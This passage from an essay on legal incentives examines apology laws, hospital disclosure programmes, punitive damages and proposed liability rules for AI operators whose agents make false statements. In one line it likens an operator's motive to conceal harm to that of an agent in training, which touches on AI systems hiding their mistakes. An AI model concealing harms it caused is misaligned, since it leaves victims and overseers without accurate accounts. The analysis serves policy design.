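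McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi reached a much less favourable conclusion in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019). They obtained eight years of claims from an insurer that covered 90% of American physicians in one specialty, including claims that ended without payment. For physicians who regularly performed surgery, apology laws made no substantial difference. For the others, the laws increased the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment. The likely reason is that some patients learn of an error only through the apology and can then sue using other evidence.

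If this explanation is right, it should worry operators of agents even more, since the person an agent has harmed often doesn't know that an agent was involved. But a rise in claims may mean that the laws are working for victims, because a patient who learns of an error and receives compensation is better off than one who never finds out.

An experiment by Robbennolt, *Apologies and Legal Settlement* (2003), suggests that many of the laws also protect the wrong kind of apology. Laws like California's protect only expressions of sympathy. Robbennolt asked 145 people to imagine that a cyclist had injured them and then offered to settle. Without an apology, 52% were inclined to accept, compared with 73% when the cyclist apologised and took responsibility, and 35% when the cyclist expressed only sympathy.

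Hospitals that combined admission with repair have had better results. The University of Michigan's health system began to investigate errors, tell patients about them and offer compensation when it was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan during the period, so the programme may not explain the whole decline.

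### Making it pay to own up

An operator deciding whether to admit a harm has much the same incentive to hide it as an agent in training does. Suppose a false accusation does $100,000 of damage, and the victim has a 30% chance of tracing it to the operator. The operator would pay $30,000 on average if it stayed silent and $100,000 if it admitted the harm. A law that protects only the apology barely changes this incentive, because the victim still learns whom to sue.

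Polinsky and Shavell's remedy in *Punitive Damages* (1998) is to divide the damages by the chance of being caught. An operator that hid this accusation would then pay about $333,000 if the victim found out, so silence would also cost $100,000 on average. If courts halved the damages for operators that came forward and repaired the harm, as the English judge did for Nail's publisher, owning up would cost $50,000 and would clearly be the better choice. But if the discount is too large, operators will have little reason to prevent the harm.

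In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), the law professor Eugene Volokh suggests that once someone reports a specific falsehood to an AI company, the company should have to block it or risk liability for repeating it. This would work better for a chatbot whose maker controls every answer than for an agent's post, which is already on other people's sites by the time the complaint arrives. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ayres and Balkin would judge AI systems by objective standards of care, since looking for a program's intentions is futile. Under their approach, the agent's remorse would be irrelevant, but it could matter a great deal whether the operator had a working complaints procedure.

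Aviation has a narrower kind of protection that legislators could copy. American pilots who report an accidental violation to a confidential NASA system within ten days can usually avoid a fine or the suspension of their licence. The protection doesn't extend to accidents or crimes, and the regulator can still record the violation. A similar rule for agents could stop courts from using an agent's incident report to prove the operator's negligence, provided the operator sent the report to the victim within a few days. The underlying log would still be available as evidence, and the operator would lose the protection if it left the false statement online. Amsel would then get the facts while they were still useful to her, and the newsletter wouldn't be protected just for sending an automated apology.
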